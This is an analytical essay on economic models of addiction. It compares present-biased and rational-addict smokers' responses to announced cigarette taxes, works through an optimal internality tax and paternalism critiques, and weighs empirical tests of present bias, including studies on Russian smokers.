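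For the naive smoker, the formulas also limit how large this difference can get. Her early cut divided by the exponential smoker's is β(1 + λ)/(1 + λ\*), where λ is her own. Her λ is never smaller than λ\*, so the ratio is at least β, and it is below 1 when β is below 1. A naive smoker with β = 0.7 therefore makes at least 70 percent of the early cut that an exponential smoker with the same tastes would make. Present bias makes her give less weight to the news, but it also makes her less concerned about the stock. That concern normally steadies her smoking, so with less of it she reacts more to whatever she does take into account.

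Gruber and Köszegi call their model's predictions about forward-looking behaviour "virtually identical" to those of rational addiction. For people with the same tastes, that is a bit strong, since a gap of a quarter is not negligible. But nobody observes C, F and H. An observer who sees a smoker cut 3 cigarettes in advance cannot know that an exponential smoker with her tastes would have cut 4, and a somewhat different craving could explain the smaller number just as well as present bias could. Comparing responses to taxes at different distances in the future might help in principle, if anyone could measure them precisely enough.

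### How addictive the good has to be

A smoker cuts down early only if the habit effect outweighs her wish to smoke while cigarettes are cheap. For an exponential smoker, it does whenever the good is addictive to her. Gruber and Köszegi note that for a present-biased smoker, the good must be more strongly addictive than that.

The table shows why for the naive smoker. Her early response contains λ\*, the exponential smoker's λ, in place of her own. If the craving C varies and the other invented values stay the same, a sophisticated smoker with β = 0.7 is addicted when C is above 0.14. A naive smoker is addicted there too, since her λ is at least as large, but the exponential smoker is addicted only above 0.2. Between 0.14 and 0.2, a naive smoker is addicted but expects to behave from next month like someone who isn't. She sees little point in weakening a habit that she thinks won't control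 her, so she smokes more when she hears of a coming price rise.

The sophisticated smoker also smokes more in advance in that range, and up to a C of about 0.204. With these numbers, present bias lowers the C needed for addiction but not the C needed for cutting down early. In this model, an addict smokes more before a price rise only if she is present-biased.

This exception probably doesn't matter much for cigarettes. Gruber and Köszegi think physiological and other evidence points to a fairly high λ for smoking, and new mothers did smoke less after states announced tax increases. It could matter for beer or other goods that people find only mildly habit-forming.

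### What else the result assumes

The proof that λ settles at a constant value requires β to be at least one half. Below that, Gruber and Köszegi can't rule out a smoker who alternates between binges and quitting cold turkey, although they doubt this would usually happen. Most estimates meet the requirement. Besides the weekly experiments behind their figure of 0.7, Gruber and Köszegi cite monthly discount rates of 20 to 30 percent found by the economist Richard Thaler, and a β of 0.6 that Laibson used for yearly decisions.

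Even when λ is well-behaved, a sophisticated smoker could respond to a permanent tax by smoking a great deal more now. If the tax will keep her from smoking much later on, she has less need to restrain herself now to influence her future behaviour. Gruber and Köszegi find a drastic increase implausible and rule it out by assuming that δ(1 − d)(1 + λ) is below 1. This assumption isn't very restrictive when the habit fades quickly. If at least half the stock wears off each month, it holds for any λ below 1.

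They don't think the underlying motive is absurd, though. Their example is a young professional who gets very drunk just before starting a new job, knowing the job is too important to let the drinking continue. The job, like a tax, is an expected restraint on later consumption, and it leads to more consumption beforehand.

The model also leaves out saving and assumes that the smoker spends each month's income within the month. With savings, a sophisticated smoker could use both her wealth and her habit to influence her later behaviour. Gruber and Köszegi solved a version with saving and found some odd possibilities. For instance, if being richer made her more prone to addiction, she might spend money on other things to stay poor enough to be safe. I don't expect saving to overturn the main result for cigarettes, since many smokers have low incomes and save little, and Becker and Murphy's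 price analysis similarly holds the value of money fixed. I am less confident about cocaine and fine wine, which cost much more.

A simpler limitation is that the straight-line rule allows negative amounts of smoking. Someone who smokes two cigarettes a day can't cut three, so the formulas describe only people who smoke enough to make the predicted cut.

### Smokers who either smoke or don't

In the quadratic model, a smoker can cut down by any amount. O'Donoghue and Rabin let her choose only whether or not to smoke each month, and this restriction can eliminate the early response.

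In the simplest version, a single month of abstinence clears the habit completely. A tax due in October will make an established smoker quit, and she will have one miserable month whenever she does it. If she quits in September, she goes through that month early and loses a month of smoking at the old price. Waiting until October doesn't make the miserable month any worse, because another month of smoking doesn't make her any more addicted, so she waits. Gruber and Köszegi, who added prices to this version, found that exponential, naive and sophisticated smokers all behave this way.

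The result weakens if the habit fades gradually. Someone who started smoking recently is still building up her stock, and another month of smoking will make quitting harder, so she may have reason to quit before the tax takes effect. A smoker whose stock has already reached its maximum still has no such reason. On this account, the smokers who respond to an announcement of the tax should be the newer ones.

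O'Donoghue and Rabin's own analysis of prices also lets the habit fade gradually. They find that exponential discounters and naive people smoke when their habit stock is above a threshold, and that an expected price rise generally raises the threshold, so fewer people smoke now. The claim that a smoker never quits early therefore holds only for established smokers in a special case, not for all-or-nothing smoking in general.

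Their analysis has an exception, the naive smoker who always believes she is about to quit. Each month, she decides whether to smoke for one more month and then never again, so next month's price seems irrelevant to her. Researchers who looked only at her response to announced taxes would call her myopic, but she does give weight to the future harm of smoking and is instead wrong about whether she will still be smoking.

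O'Donoghue and Rabin say that this complete lack of response is an artifact of allowing only two choices. In the quadratic model, a naive smoker who plans to cut down a lot still usually plans to smoke something, so next month's price matters to her. But the example shows that we can't safely infer myopia from a missing response either, because a smoker may also ignore next month's price if she is sure she will have quit by then.

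### Smokers who hold themselves to a line

The formula for the sophisticated smoker also assumes that her rule for smoking is smooth, meaning that slightly more stock always leads to only slightly different smoking. This assumption is the hardest to defend. Her rule has to be the best one to follow given that she will keep following it, but more than one rule can meet this condition, and Gruber and Köszegi consider only the smooth ones.

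Many people who struggle with addiction abstain or keep to a small amount, and treat a single lapse as the end of the effort, so they don't seem to live by a smooth rule. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) shows that a sophisticated present-biased person can have good reason to behave this way. The model combines Becker and Murphy's habit stock with β and δ, as Gruber and Köszegi do. A bright-line rule sets a threshold for the stock. The person keeps consuming little while her stock is at or below the threshold, but if it goes above, her consumption climbs to a high level and stays there.

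A bright-line rule restrains a present-biased smoker because one extra cigarette today could end all her future moderation. Under a smooth rule, she would return after a small lapse to the level of smoking she was heading for anyway, so restraint today would achieve little. The bright-line rule needs no outside enforcement, because once she has crossed the line she expects to smoke heavily, and given that expectation, she chooses to do so.

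Dong proves that when δ is high enough, a person without a bright-line rule always ends up consuming excessively, meaning more than even a time-consistent person whose ordinary discounting is just as heavy overall. A person with a bright-line rule who starts below the line avoids this. If the good is also addictive enough, then for any equilibrium without a bright line there is another with one that she would prefer at every date, at least when her starting stock is near or above the line. Under these conditions, a sophisticated smoker would therefore prefer a bright-line rule to the smooth rules behind Gruber and Köszegi's price formulas.

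The theory shows that both kinds of rule can sustain themselves, but it doesn't explain how a person gets from one to the other, so it leaves open whether she would manage the exchange. Gruber and Köszegi's restriction is still a reasonable way to get a definite prediction, but that prediction doesn't apply to sophisticated smokers in general.

Dong's model has no changing prices, so it doesn't cover how a person with a bright line would respond to an announced tax. The formulas in the table don't apply either, because they require smoking to rise by the same λ for each unit of stock, and at a bright line it can jump. A person who already abstains has nothing to cut, and one who limits herself to five cigarettes a day out of fear of relapse may still smoke five when she hears about the tax. The tax might even weaken her resolve, because it would make her smoke less after a relapse, so she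 would fear relapse less.

Dong's analysis of unexpected cravings suggests that such people could be very sensitive to small changes. When the line permits some smoking and crossing it leads to a sudden jump in consumption, a smoker exactly at the line must be indifferent between staying there and bingeing. If she strictly preferred to stay, she would return to the line after a tiny lapse, and the threat of relapse would not be credible. A slight, temporary increase in craving is therefore enough to make her cross it. A line at complete abstinence generally survives a small shock, because smoking can't go below zero to undo a lapse.

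Naive smokers don't have these rules in the quadratic case that Dong examines, because they see no future weakness to guard against, and exponential smokers almost never have them. This complication therefore doesn't affect their price responses. To predict what sophisticated smokers do when a state announces a tax, we would need to know which rule they follow as well as β, δ and their tastes.

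## Two smokers with nearly the same demand and different interests

Even if every smoker followed a smooth rule, responses to prices might not show who is present-biased. Using Gruber and Köszegi's formulas, we can construct two smokers, A and B, who respond almost identically to price changes, although A is present-biased and B is a rational addict.

Smoker A is sophisticated, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 per month. She discounts everything after this month by 30 percent but treats all later months alike. Her habit stock loses 60 percent each month (d = 0.6) and her craving C is 0.7. F and H, which measure how quickly pleasure fades and how quickly harm grows, are both 1. Her response to the stock, λ, solves

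λ = (C + F) / {F + δ(1 − d)²[(1 + (1 − β)λ)(C − Fλ) + β(H − Cλ)]} − 1

Since λ is on both sides, we need a value that makes the two sides equal. At λ = 0.55, the right-hand side is 1.7/1.097 − 1, which is also 0.55.

Suppose the price rises permanently today and A smokes one pack less this month. If the price had risen last month, she would have made that cut then and her stock would now be 0.4 lower, so she would smoke another 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 packs less this month, for a total cut of 1.22. As her stock continues to fall, her cut grows towards 1/(1 − 0.55 × 0.4/0.6) = 1.58 packs. If the price will not rise until next month, the formula for sophisticated smokers gives a cut this month of (0.604 − 0.466)/(1 − 0.466) = 0.258 packs.

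Smoker B discounts exponentially. The responses of 1.22 and 1.58 depend only on λ and d, so she shares them with A if she has the same λ and d. Because she discounts exponentially, her response to next month's price is qλ/(1 − q), where q is δ(1 − d). Setting this equal to 0.258 gives q = 0.319 and δ = 0.797. With that δ, B needs a craving of 0.701 instead of 0.7 to have a λ of 0.55.

| | Smoker A | Smoker B |
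|---|---|---|
| β | 0.7 | 1 |
| δ per month | 1 | 0.797 |
| Craving, C | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| Response to the stock, λ | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Cut this month if the price rises today | 1 | 1 |
| Cut this month if the price rose last month | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Cut this month if the price will rise next month | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Cut in the long run | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The table measures each woman's cuts relative to her own response to a price rise today, but those responses are nearly equal too, with B's less than a tenth of a percent smaller for the same price rise. We can also make the two women smoke the same amount initially by adjusting how much B enjoys her first cigarette, which changes how much she smokes but not her response to prices. Their responses differ somewhat when a price rise is two months away, but Gruber and Köszegi found their own data far too imprecise to compare announcements with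 different lead times.

### Why impatience can stand in for present bias

A's and B's demands nearly match because the habit fades quickly. When either smokes one more pack, 40 percent of it is still in her stock next month, 16 percent the month after, and 6.4 percent the month after that. A gives each of these months a weight of 0.7, while B gives them weights of 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. B therefore cares more than A about next month and less about the months after it, and these differences nearly cancel. If a unit of stock did one dollar of harm every month, A would count 46.7 cents of future harm against the pack and B would count 46.8 cents.

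B's impatience is hard to believe. A δ of 0.797 a month means that she values something a year from now at about 7 percent of its value today, and few people plan their lives this way. An economist could reasonably dismiss B for that reason, but only by relying on evidence from saving, borrowing and laboratory choices, because nothing in the four price responses rules B out.

Dismissing B also doesn't help the case for rational addiction, because she is the rational addict. Experiments that cover a single month often find discount rates like hers. An economist who uses such a rate for the first month and a lower one for later months is assuming present bias.

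In a less extreme example, A has β = 0.9 and everything else about her stays the same. Her λ is then 0.513, and the matching exponential smoker has a δ of 0.936 and values next year at about 45 percent of this year. This smoker is still impatient, but less so than the one implied by the value of one third that Gruber and Köszegi got when they repeated the standard test of rational addiction. Experiments they cite found yearly discount rates of about 40 percent, so an exponential smoker like this is much harder to dismiss.

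### The tax that would help A

In March, B wants to smoke exactly as much in April as she will, while A wants to smoke less than she will. Part of the harm A does to herself is therefore an internality, meaning harm to her future self that she doesn't fully weigh when she chooses how much to smoke.

Economists usually justify cigarette taxes by the costs smokers impose on others. If all smokers were like B, there would be no other reason for a tax, however much they harmed themselves. For smokers like A, Gruber and Köszegi calculate an additional tax, judging the result by A's long-run preferences. They assume that the tax is constant, that shops pass it on in full, and that the government returns the revenue to smokers in lump sums.

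Let D be the total future harm from one more pack, in dollars, with later months discounted by δ but not by β. By her long-run preferences, A should stop at the pack whose pleasure exceeds its shop price by D. We add nothing for the later smoking that this pack encourages, because if she smokes the right amount in every month, the pleasure of a little more smoking later just equals its price plus its future harm. The best tax is therefore D minus the amount A already subtracts for future effects when she decides whether to buy her last pack.

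If she simply counted a share β of the harm, the difference would be (1 − β)D. But A is sophisticated, so her wish to restrain her later smoking gives her an extra reason to hold back. The tax can be smaller by that amount. Gruber and Köszegi's formula, with q again standing for δ(1 − d), is

tax = (1 − β)D × [1 − q(1 + λ)] / [1 − q(1 + (1 − β)λ)]

They estimate D at $30.45 a pack. A counts 70 percent of that, or $21.32, and her worry about her later smoking raises the amount she counts to $23.95. The remaining $6.50 is her optimal tax. The formula gives the same answer, since the fraction is 0.380/0.534 = 0.712, and 0.712 × 0.3 × $30.45 is $6.50. B has β = 1, so 1 − β and her tax are both zero. For the milder pair, the taxes are about $2.08 and zero.

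The same reasoning leads to an odd result in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (Gruber and Koszegi 2002), where the best tax on an addictive good is lower than the best tax on an equally harmful good that isn't addictive. If smoking today didn't affect how much A wanted to smoke later, she would gain nothing by restraining her later self, and her best tax would be $9.14. The best tax would also be $9.14 for a naive smoker with the same β, who doesn't try to restrain her later self.

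The formula treats the harm from each unit of stock as constant. Taken literally, this contradicts the rest of the model, in which a larger stock makes smoking more pleasurable, so the harm from the stock depends on how much she smokes. Gruber and Kőszegi (2004), in *Tax incidence when individuals are time-inconsistent*, acknowledge this and suggest reading the constant as an average. They argue that the damage to health matters far more for welfare than the effect on future pleasure. That seems reasonable for cigarettes, but using an average makes $6.50 an approximation even if every other number is right.

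### What happens if both pay it

If the government charges A and B $6.50 a pack and returns the money, they cut their smoking by the same number of packs. Under the formula's assumptions, the first pack A gives up was costing her $6.50 more than it was worth to her, and the last was costing her barely more than it was worth, so she gains an average of $3.25 per pack. The first pack B gives up was worth barely more to her than its full cost, and the last was worth $6.50 more, so she loses an average of $3.25 per pack.

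A smaller tax would help A more than it hurt B. For each pack given up, a tax of $1 would give A an average gain of $6 and cost B an average of 50 cents. A government that thought a smoker equally likely to be A or B would still have reason to tax her, and by this calculation the best tax would be $3.25. But it couldn't get those odds from the price responses in the table, because the responses are the same for A and B.

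The same ambiguity affects the debate over whether cigarette taxes are unfair to poor people, who smoke more than rich people. In the 2002 paper, Gruber and Koszegi show that the answer depends partly on why poor people smoke more. If poor smokers have a lower β, a tax does more to help them with self-control, so the usual estimates exaggerate its burden on them. If they have a lower δ, other things equal, the tax burdens them more, because the future harm it prevents matters less to them.

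### How large the tax might be

Smoker A is hypothetical. In their 2001 estimates, Gruber and Köszegi assumed β = 0.9 and δ = 1 per month, which they describe as a modest self-control problem.

To estimate D, they counted only the years of life that smokers lose. They valued a worker's life at $6.4 million, the midpoint of a range in a review by the economist Kip Viscusi. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, this makes an additional year at the end of a smoker's life worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, and dividing the loss among all the packs they smoke gives $30.45 a pack. In 2002, with a discount rate of 3 percent and more detailed data on age, the figure was $35.64.

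These figures could be too low because they leave out coughing and years of illness. They also rely on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and present-biased workers may accept too little because the pay comes sooner than much of the harm. But the figures could be too high for smokers, who seem to demand less than nonsmokers for taking such risks and so may value their own lives less.

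Gruber and Köszegi couldn't pin down λ and d, so they calculated the tax for several combinations, in dollars per pack:

| Share of the stock lost each month, d | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 2.44 | 2.19 | 1.95 |
| 0.8 | 2.70 | 2.56 | 2.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.76 |

They then narrowed the range using how quickly smoking settles after a tax increase. In their data, smoking changed only 0.126 times as much from month 7 to month 13 as it did from month 1 to month 7. If λ were 0.9 and d were 0.5, this ratio would have been 0.74, because a strong habit that fades slowly takes a long time to adjust. A λ of 0.7 and a d of 0.6 imply a ratio of about 0.10, close to what they observed. After ruling out the 33-cent case, they concluded that the best tax is at least about a dollar a pack.

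By comparison, they cite an estimate of 33 cents a pack for the harm that smokers do to others, not counting second-hand smoke or low birth weight. State and federal taxes averaged 65 cents at the time, so an internality tax of a dollar would be a large addition.

But a dollar is a lower bound only if β is 0.9 or less and D is about right. With λ = 0.7 and d = 0.6, raising β to 0.97 reduces the tax from $1.70 to 49 cents, and raising it to 1 eliminates the tax. The speed of adjustment can't help determine β because it depends only on λ and d, and it is exactly the same for A and B.

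Lower values of β raise the estimates. In 2004, Gruber and Kőszegi summarized theirs as $1 to $2 for slightly time-inconsistent smokers and $5 to $10 for considerably inconsistent ones. Lowering the long-run discount factor δ from 0.97 to 0.9 a year reduces the 2002 estimate from $2.00 to $1.02 when λ = 0.7, d = 0.6 and β = 0.9. Most of the harm comes at the end of life, so even ordinary impatience greatly reduces its present value.

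### Whose preferences should count

The $6.50 tax follows from A's long-run preferences. But in April A wants to smoke, and it isn't obvious that what she wanted in March should count for more.

Gruber and Köszegi defend the long-run standard by asking how A would vote today on a tax that starts next month. She would pay the tax only in future months, which β reduces equally, so β doesn't affect her choice and she would vote by her long-run preferences. Their 2004 paper adds O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument that the extra weight A gives to April matters only to her April self, so it may be reasonable to ignore it when judging her life as a whole.

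Jonathan Gruber made the case less formally in the magazine Regulation (2002). He wrote that smokers would like a way to bind themselves, and that a tax provides one they can't easily undo.

Critics reply that this favors one side of a conflict within a person without showing that it is the right side. Whitman, in *Against the New Paternalism*, argues that the theory of internalities "takes sides" in this way. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, add that even if inconsistent preferences were irrational, this wouldn't entitle anyone to pick one set as the person's true preferences.

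*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) examines the work of the economist Robert Sugden, who makes a related criticism. Sugden objects to the idea that people have hidden, consistent preferences that an inner rational agent would act on if psychology didn't interfere. This is a good objection to calling A's April choice a mistake, since she may know all the facts when she lights the cigarette. It is weaker against the voting argument, which relies on preferences that A really has and would express if asked in advance.

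Regret doesn't settle the matter either. *Anti-Anti-Anti-Paternalism* (2007) cites research in which people who chose the present over the future regretted it soon afterwards, but after enough time had passed, the people with regrets were those who had chosen the future. They may wish they had worked less and enjoyed themselves more. Probably few former smokers wish they had kept smoking, but the research shows that people looking back don't always favor the patient choice.

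Thomas Firey, the managing editor of *Regulation*, objected that a person's future self might never exist. Someone who is going to die in a car crash would pay the tax to protect an old age she never reaches. A government can partly answer this by allowing for the chance of early death when it estimates the harm, as people do when they save for retirement. Firey also claimed that a future self isn't entitled to overrule present preferences, which doesn't depend on how likely she is to reach old age. But A's present preferences include a wish to smoke less next month, so respecting them doesn't obviously mean never intervening.

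Suppose that only A's preferences today matter. Gruber and Köszegi call this the "dictatorship of the present" and note that economists commonly assume it. A would like to smoke untaxed this month and have the government restrain her from next month on. If the tax must be the same every month, she will usually compromise on one below $6.50. But if δ = 1 and the future has no end, this one month hardly matters and she chooses the full $6.50.

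So giving today's self complete authority produces nearly the same tax as the long-run standard, as long as δ is close to 1 and β isn't too low. To get a tax of zero for A, critics need a different principle, that A's self in each month should decide how much she smokes that month. This is a coherent view about liberty, and many people will find it attractive, but it means ignoring what A wants today for the months to come.

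A more cautious standard would allow only changes that every one of A's selves would accept. A small tax passes this test in Gruber and Köszegi's model. Each month, A gives up a little smoking she was nearly indifferent about, so her loss is tiny. She gets a real benefit in return, because she will smoke less in later months and her later selves will start with a smaller habit stock. The argument depends on returning the revenue, since otherwise she would also lose the tax on every pack she still buys. It supports some tax but doesn't show that $6.50 is the right amount.

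Rasmusen (2012) gets a similar result without present bias. In his model, a person has three selves at different dates and can't borrow against future income. Suppressing a vice and transferring money from a future self to the present one can make every self better off, because the future self gains from the healthier past and the money compensates the present self.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) look for a standard that never overrules a person's choices. One option counts as better than another only if the person's choices between them are unambiguous. If A turns down April's cigarettes in March and accepts them in April, her choices conflict, so neither option counts as better. The standard avoids favoring one of her choices over the other, but it gives no answer about the choices that a tax is supposed to improve.

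B's tax of zero also depends on a judgment about whose preferences count. In *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Rizzo and Whitman respond to the economist Bryan Caplan's view that any discounting of future utility is irrational. If Caplan is right, B also smokes too much. Suppose a pack does $30.45 of undiscounted harm, which arrives as her stock wears off. B counts only $21.39 of it, so she would need a tax of about $9.06, which is more than A's. If the harm comes decades later, as early death does, she counts almost none of it.

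Gruber and Köszegi recognize a version of this problem when they write that even if a lifetime of smoking is best from a 20-year-old's point of view, she may dislike the effects at 40. They set the issue aside because they want a tax that corrects only self-control problems. The usual claim that a rational addict needs no protection from herself therefore assumes that it is acceptable for her to discount her later life as steeply as she likes. This is a moral assumption that we can't test by observing demand for cigarettes.

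Economists also disagree about whether governments should act even if A would be better off smoking less. Whitman compares the theory of internalities to the theory of externalities before 1960, when Ronald Coase showed that people can sometimes settle conflicts over externalities by bargaining. A person might likewise bargain with herself, or find some private way to keep her resolutions, and governments make mistakes too. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that private solutions work well enough. If one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote. A smoker could also sign a contract that penalized her for smoking, but it would be hard to prove in court that she had smoked.

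Gruber and Köszegi admit that smuggling can undermine a high tax, and that a government in their model can itself lack self-control. An announced tax makes people smoke less before it starts, so by the time it is due they are less addicted and the best tax is lower. If smokers expect the government to back down, the announcement loses some of its effect. Viscusi (2002), in *The New Cigarette Paternalism*, argues that there are better ways to address smoking than ever-increasing taxes, although Gruber and Köszegi rely on his review for the value of a life. Someone could accept their estimate of the harm, and even accept A's long-run preferences as the right standard, and still agree with Viscusi.

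## Whether prices and quantities alone can reveal present bias

The present-biased smoker A and the rational addict B respond almost identically to a price rise next month, but their responses to a rise two months away differ more. If a price rise today would make each smoke 1 pack less, the same rise two months away would make A smoke 0.155 packs less and B 0.127 packs less. So rational addiction and present bias are not observationally equivalent on all possible data. A researcher with only prices and quantities could in principle tell A from B, but would have to measure a difference of about 3 percent of a pack.

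### A test that uses prices two months away

In their working paper, Gruber and Köszegi base a test on this difference. The researcher assumes that the smoker discounts exponentially and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the smoker is really A, and the researcher has measured all her responses perfectly.

1. A's cut is 1.22 times as large if the price rose last month as it is if the price rises today. The extra 0.22 comes from her smaller habit stock, and equals (1 − d)λ.
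2. Her long-run cut is 1.58 times her immediate one. This ratio equals 1/[1 − λ(1 − d)/d], so together with the first step it gives d = 0.6 and λ = 0.55.
3. Her cut for next month's price is 0.258 times her immediate one. For an exponential smoker, this number would be q*λ/(1 − q*), where q* is δ(1 − d). Solving for δ gives 0.797.
4. An exponential smoker with these values would respond q*(1 + λ) = 0.49 times as much to a price two months away as to a price one month away. A responds 0.60 times as much.

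The first three steps reconstruct B, and the fourth shows that A is not B. In the third step, the researcher attributes the low weight A gives next month to δ, which makes A look steeply impatient in every later month too. A is less impatient about those later months, so news about a price loses less of its effect as the price moves further away than the estimated δ implies. Gruber and Köszegi prove that the ratio in the fourth step is too high for naive smokers and, as long as δ(1 − d)(1 + λ) is below 1, for sophisticated ones, so the researcher doesn't need to know which kind A is.

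Dividing the response to a future price by the response to a past one gives a valid estimate of δ only if the price changes are temporary or the habit stock wears off completely within one period. Only one of the announced tax changes in the sample was temporary.

Gruber and Köszegi couldn't carry out the test. Even when they pooled all the months between a tax increase's enactment and the date it took effect, their estimate of the anticipatory response was only 2.3 times its standard error. When they split those months by how long remained before the increase took effect, the estimates were too imprecise to compare.

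By a rough calculation, the researchers had far too little data to tell 0.155 from 0.127. If their pooled estimate had measured A's response of 0.258, its standard error would have been about 0.112. Telling the two values apart with ordinary confidence requires a standard error of about half the gap between them, or 0.014, which is eight times smaller. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take about 60 times as much data. Between 1989 and 1996, three or four tax increases a year came with at least a full month's notice, and at that rate collecting the data would take nearly 500 years.

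Even this estimate is optimistic, because it pools all the months. Of the 28 tax increases with a full month's notice, only 17 had two months' notice. The researcher also has to estimate d, λ and δ, each of which adds error. The estimate also assumes that A has a fairly serious self-control problem. If A has a milder one, with β = 0.9, the value used for Gruber and Köszegi's tax estimates, the gap is slightly less than 0.01, and by the same calculation the researcher would need more than 700 times as much data.

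Larger taxes would help more than additional small ones. A tax eight times as large should produce a response eight times as large, while the random variation in smoking stays about the same. But very large taxes would bring more smuggling and publicity, and they would lead many light smokers to quit, at which point the linear rules no longer apply.

The test can also go wrong when it uses averages, as any test on state data must. Suppose half of all smokers have δ = 1 and half have δ = 0.6. All discount exponentially and have d = 0.6, λ = 0.55 and the same immediate cut. Their average response is 0.270 to next month's price and 0.146 to a price two months away, a ratio of 0.54. A researcher who treated them as one person would expect a ratio of 0.51 and conclude that smokers are present-biased, although none of them is. The patient smokers account for more of the response to distant prices,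 so the average response fades more slowly than the researcher would expect. To avoid this mistake, researchers would need to follow the same people through several tax increases or know how much discounting varies between smokers.

### When smoking more in advance would reveal present bias

Gruber and Köszegi's formulas also imply a test that doesn't require an estimate of δ. In their model, an addict consumes more before a price rise only if she is present-biased and the good is weakly addictive. A researcher who finds both a positive λ and an increase in consumption before the price rise can therefore rule out exponential discounting. Gruber and Köszegi don't propose this test themselves.

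The effect is tiny, though. In the earlier example with F = 1, H = 0.6, d = 0.5, δ = 1 and β = 0.7, a sophisticated consumer with a craving C of 0.17 has a λ of about 0.026. If an immediate price rise would make her consume 10 units less, she consumes only 0.2 units more in the month before an announced one. Lowering C to 0.14, where she is barely addicted, raises this to less than 0.4 units. The evidence that she is addicted is just as weak, since her cut grows only from 10 units to 10.13 in the month after the price rises.

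Hoarding would easily hide an effect of this size in sales data. The prediction is also specific to Gruber and Köszegi's version of the model. In Dragone and Raggi's version, a rational addict can also consume more of a weakly addictive good before a temporary price rise. An early increase in drinking or snacking would therefore be evidence of present bias only if we already had good reason to prefer Gruber and Köszegi's version.

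### A test on Russian smokers

Piccoli and Tiezzi have tested for present bias with data that exist. The usual equation for rational addiction includes only the current price, because it assumes that the habit stock wears off within a year. If some of the stock lasts longer, last year's and next year's prices belong in the equation too:

C(t) = m₀ + m₁C(t−1) + m₂C(t+1) + n₀P(t) + n₁P(t−1) + n₂P(t+1)

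For an exponential smoker, the ratio of the consumption coefficients, m₂/m₁, and the ratio of the price coefficients, n₂/n₁, both equal δ. In Piccoli and Tiezzi's derivation, present bias lowers the first ratio but does not change the second, because β reduces the part of m₂ that comes from craving. They therefore test whether the two ratios are equal.

Dividing the first ratio by the second also gives an upper limit for β, but not an estimate of it, because β doesn't affect all of m₂. The other part of m₂ comes from the way the pleasure of smoking fades as a person smokes more.

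Piccoli and Tiezzi used a Russian household survey from 2006 to 2018, a period in which the real price of a pack roughly tripled. Their preferred version had 17,387 observations on 4,675 smokers. The coefficients on last year's and next year's smoking were 0.407 and 0.399, a ratio of 0.98. Those on last year's and next year's prices were 0.0309 and 0.0306, a ratio of 0.99. The upper limit for β was 0.991. The p-value for the test of equality was also 0.991, so they did not reject time consistency.

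They later asked whether young smokers differ from older ones. American states had been raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, partly on the argument that young people are especially prone to time-inconsistent choices. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, ran the test on Russian data from 1994 to 2020, separately for smokers aged up to 21 and those aged 30 to 65. The upper limit for β was 0.992 for the young and 0.997 for the adults, and both p-values were about 0.99. But the estimated yearly discount factor was 0.54 for the young and 0.97 for the adults.

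Piccoli and Tiezzi suggest that this is a different form of time inconsistency, in which people become more patient with age and so abandon the plans they made when they were young. The comparison is weak evidence for this because only about 2,000 observations come from young smokers, and the gap between the two groups' consumption ratios is little more than one standard error if the errors in the coefficients are roughly independent.

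### How much the Russian result can rule out

The two ratios in the first study were almost exactly equal, with a p-value of 0.991, but this doesn't show that the data could have detected a difference. The standard errors on the coefficients for last year's and next year's prices were 0.0156 and 0.0138, about half the size of the coefficients themselves, so the ratio of the two coefficients is very imprecise. If the errors are roughly independent, the upper limit of 0.991 has a standard error of about 0.7, and a true value of 0.7 or even 0.5 would be well within ordinary error.

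In three other versions of the same regression, the ratio of the price coefficients, which in theory should equal a discount factor, was −0.36, −0.62 and 0.21. Piccoli and Tiezzi have reasons to prefer their version, which does better on checks of the statistical method, but its neat result depends on two price effects that were hardly detectable in the other versions.

The three p-values are also surprisingly high. If smokers are time-consistent, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one above 0.99 should turn up about once in a hundred tests. The results don't count as three separate confirmations, because the adult samples overlap and Piccoli and Tiezzi chose their statistical instruments in both studies after trying alternatives.

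Yearly data are poorly suited to the question. In Gruber and Köszegi's tax calculations, smokers lose at least half of their habit stock each month. Almost none would be left after a year, so n₁ and n₂ would both be practically zero and their ratio would be meaningless. Piccoli and Tiezzi's estimates imply that nearly half the stock survives a whole year, so the two sets of figures can't both be right about the same stock.

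Piccoli and Tiezzi acknowledge that a year may be too long an interval to show present bias, which mostly concerns short delays. They contrast their result with a 2021 study by Blow, Browning and Crawford, which used quarterly data on Spanish households' general spending. Only 2 percent of households behaved consistently with exponential discounting, while 45 percent fitted quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with an average β of 0.836. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is more flexible, so it was bound to fit at least as many households, but the gap is large.

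The derivation also has a problem. A naive smoker's condition depends on how much she *plans* to smoke next year, which the survey doesn't record. Piccoli and Tiezzi write down her condition for several successive years and subtract one from another to cancel the terms for the distant future. These terms don't quite cancel for a naive smoker, because she doesn't do what she expected to do the year before, so her expectations change each year.

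In the follow-up, Piccoli and Tiezzi say explicitly that next year's smoking should be the amount smokers plan to smoke. They treat the gap between planned and actual smoking as measurement error, and use earlier smoking and prices to correct for it. This would work if people missed their plans at random. But a naive smoker with a large habit stock overshoots her plan by more than one with a small stock. Her stock depends on her earlier smoking, so earlier smoking is related to the error it is used to correct.

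Piccoli and Tiezzi derive their equation for a person who chooses the best plan and expects to keep to it, so it does not cover sophisticated smokers.

These last two problems turn out to matter less than they might. If smokers follow Gruber and Köszegi's straight-line rules and know the coming prices, their *actual* smoking satisfies an equation with the same six terms. (Neither pair of economists reports this, but it follows from the rules.) For smoker A, the ratios are

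m₂/m₁ = K/[(1 − d)(1 + λ)] = 0.604/0.62 = 0.97

n₂/n₁ = δ[1 + (1 − β)λ] = 1.165

Dividing the first by the second gives 0.84 for A. The result is also 0.84 for a naive smoker with the same tastes and β, and exactly 1 for B. Comparing the ratios can therefore reveal both kinds of present-biased smoker. However, neither ratio equals A's true δ of 1, and 0.84 is well above her β of 0.7.

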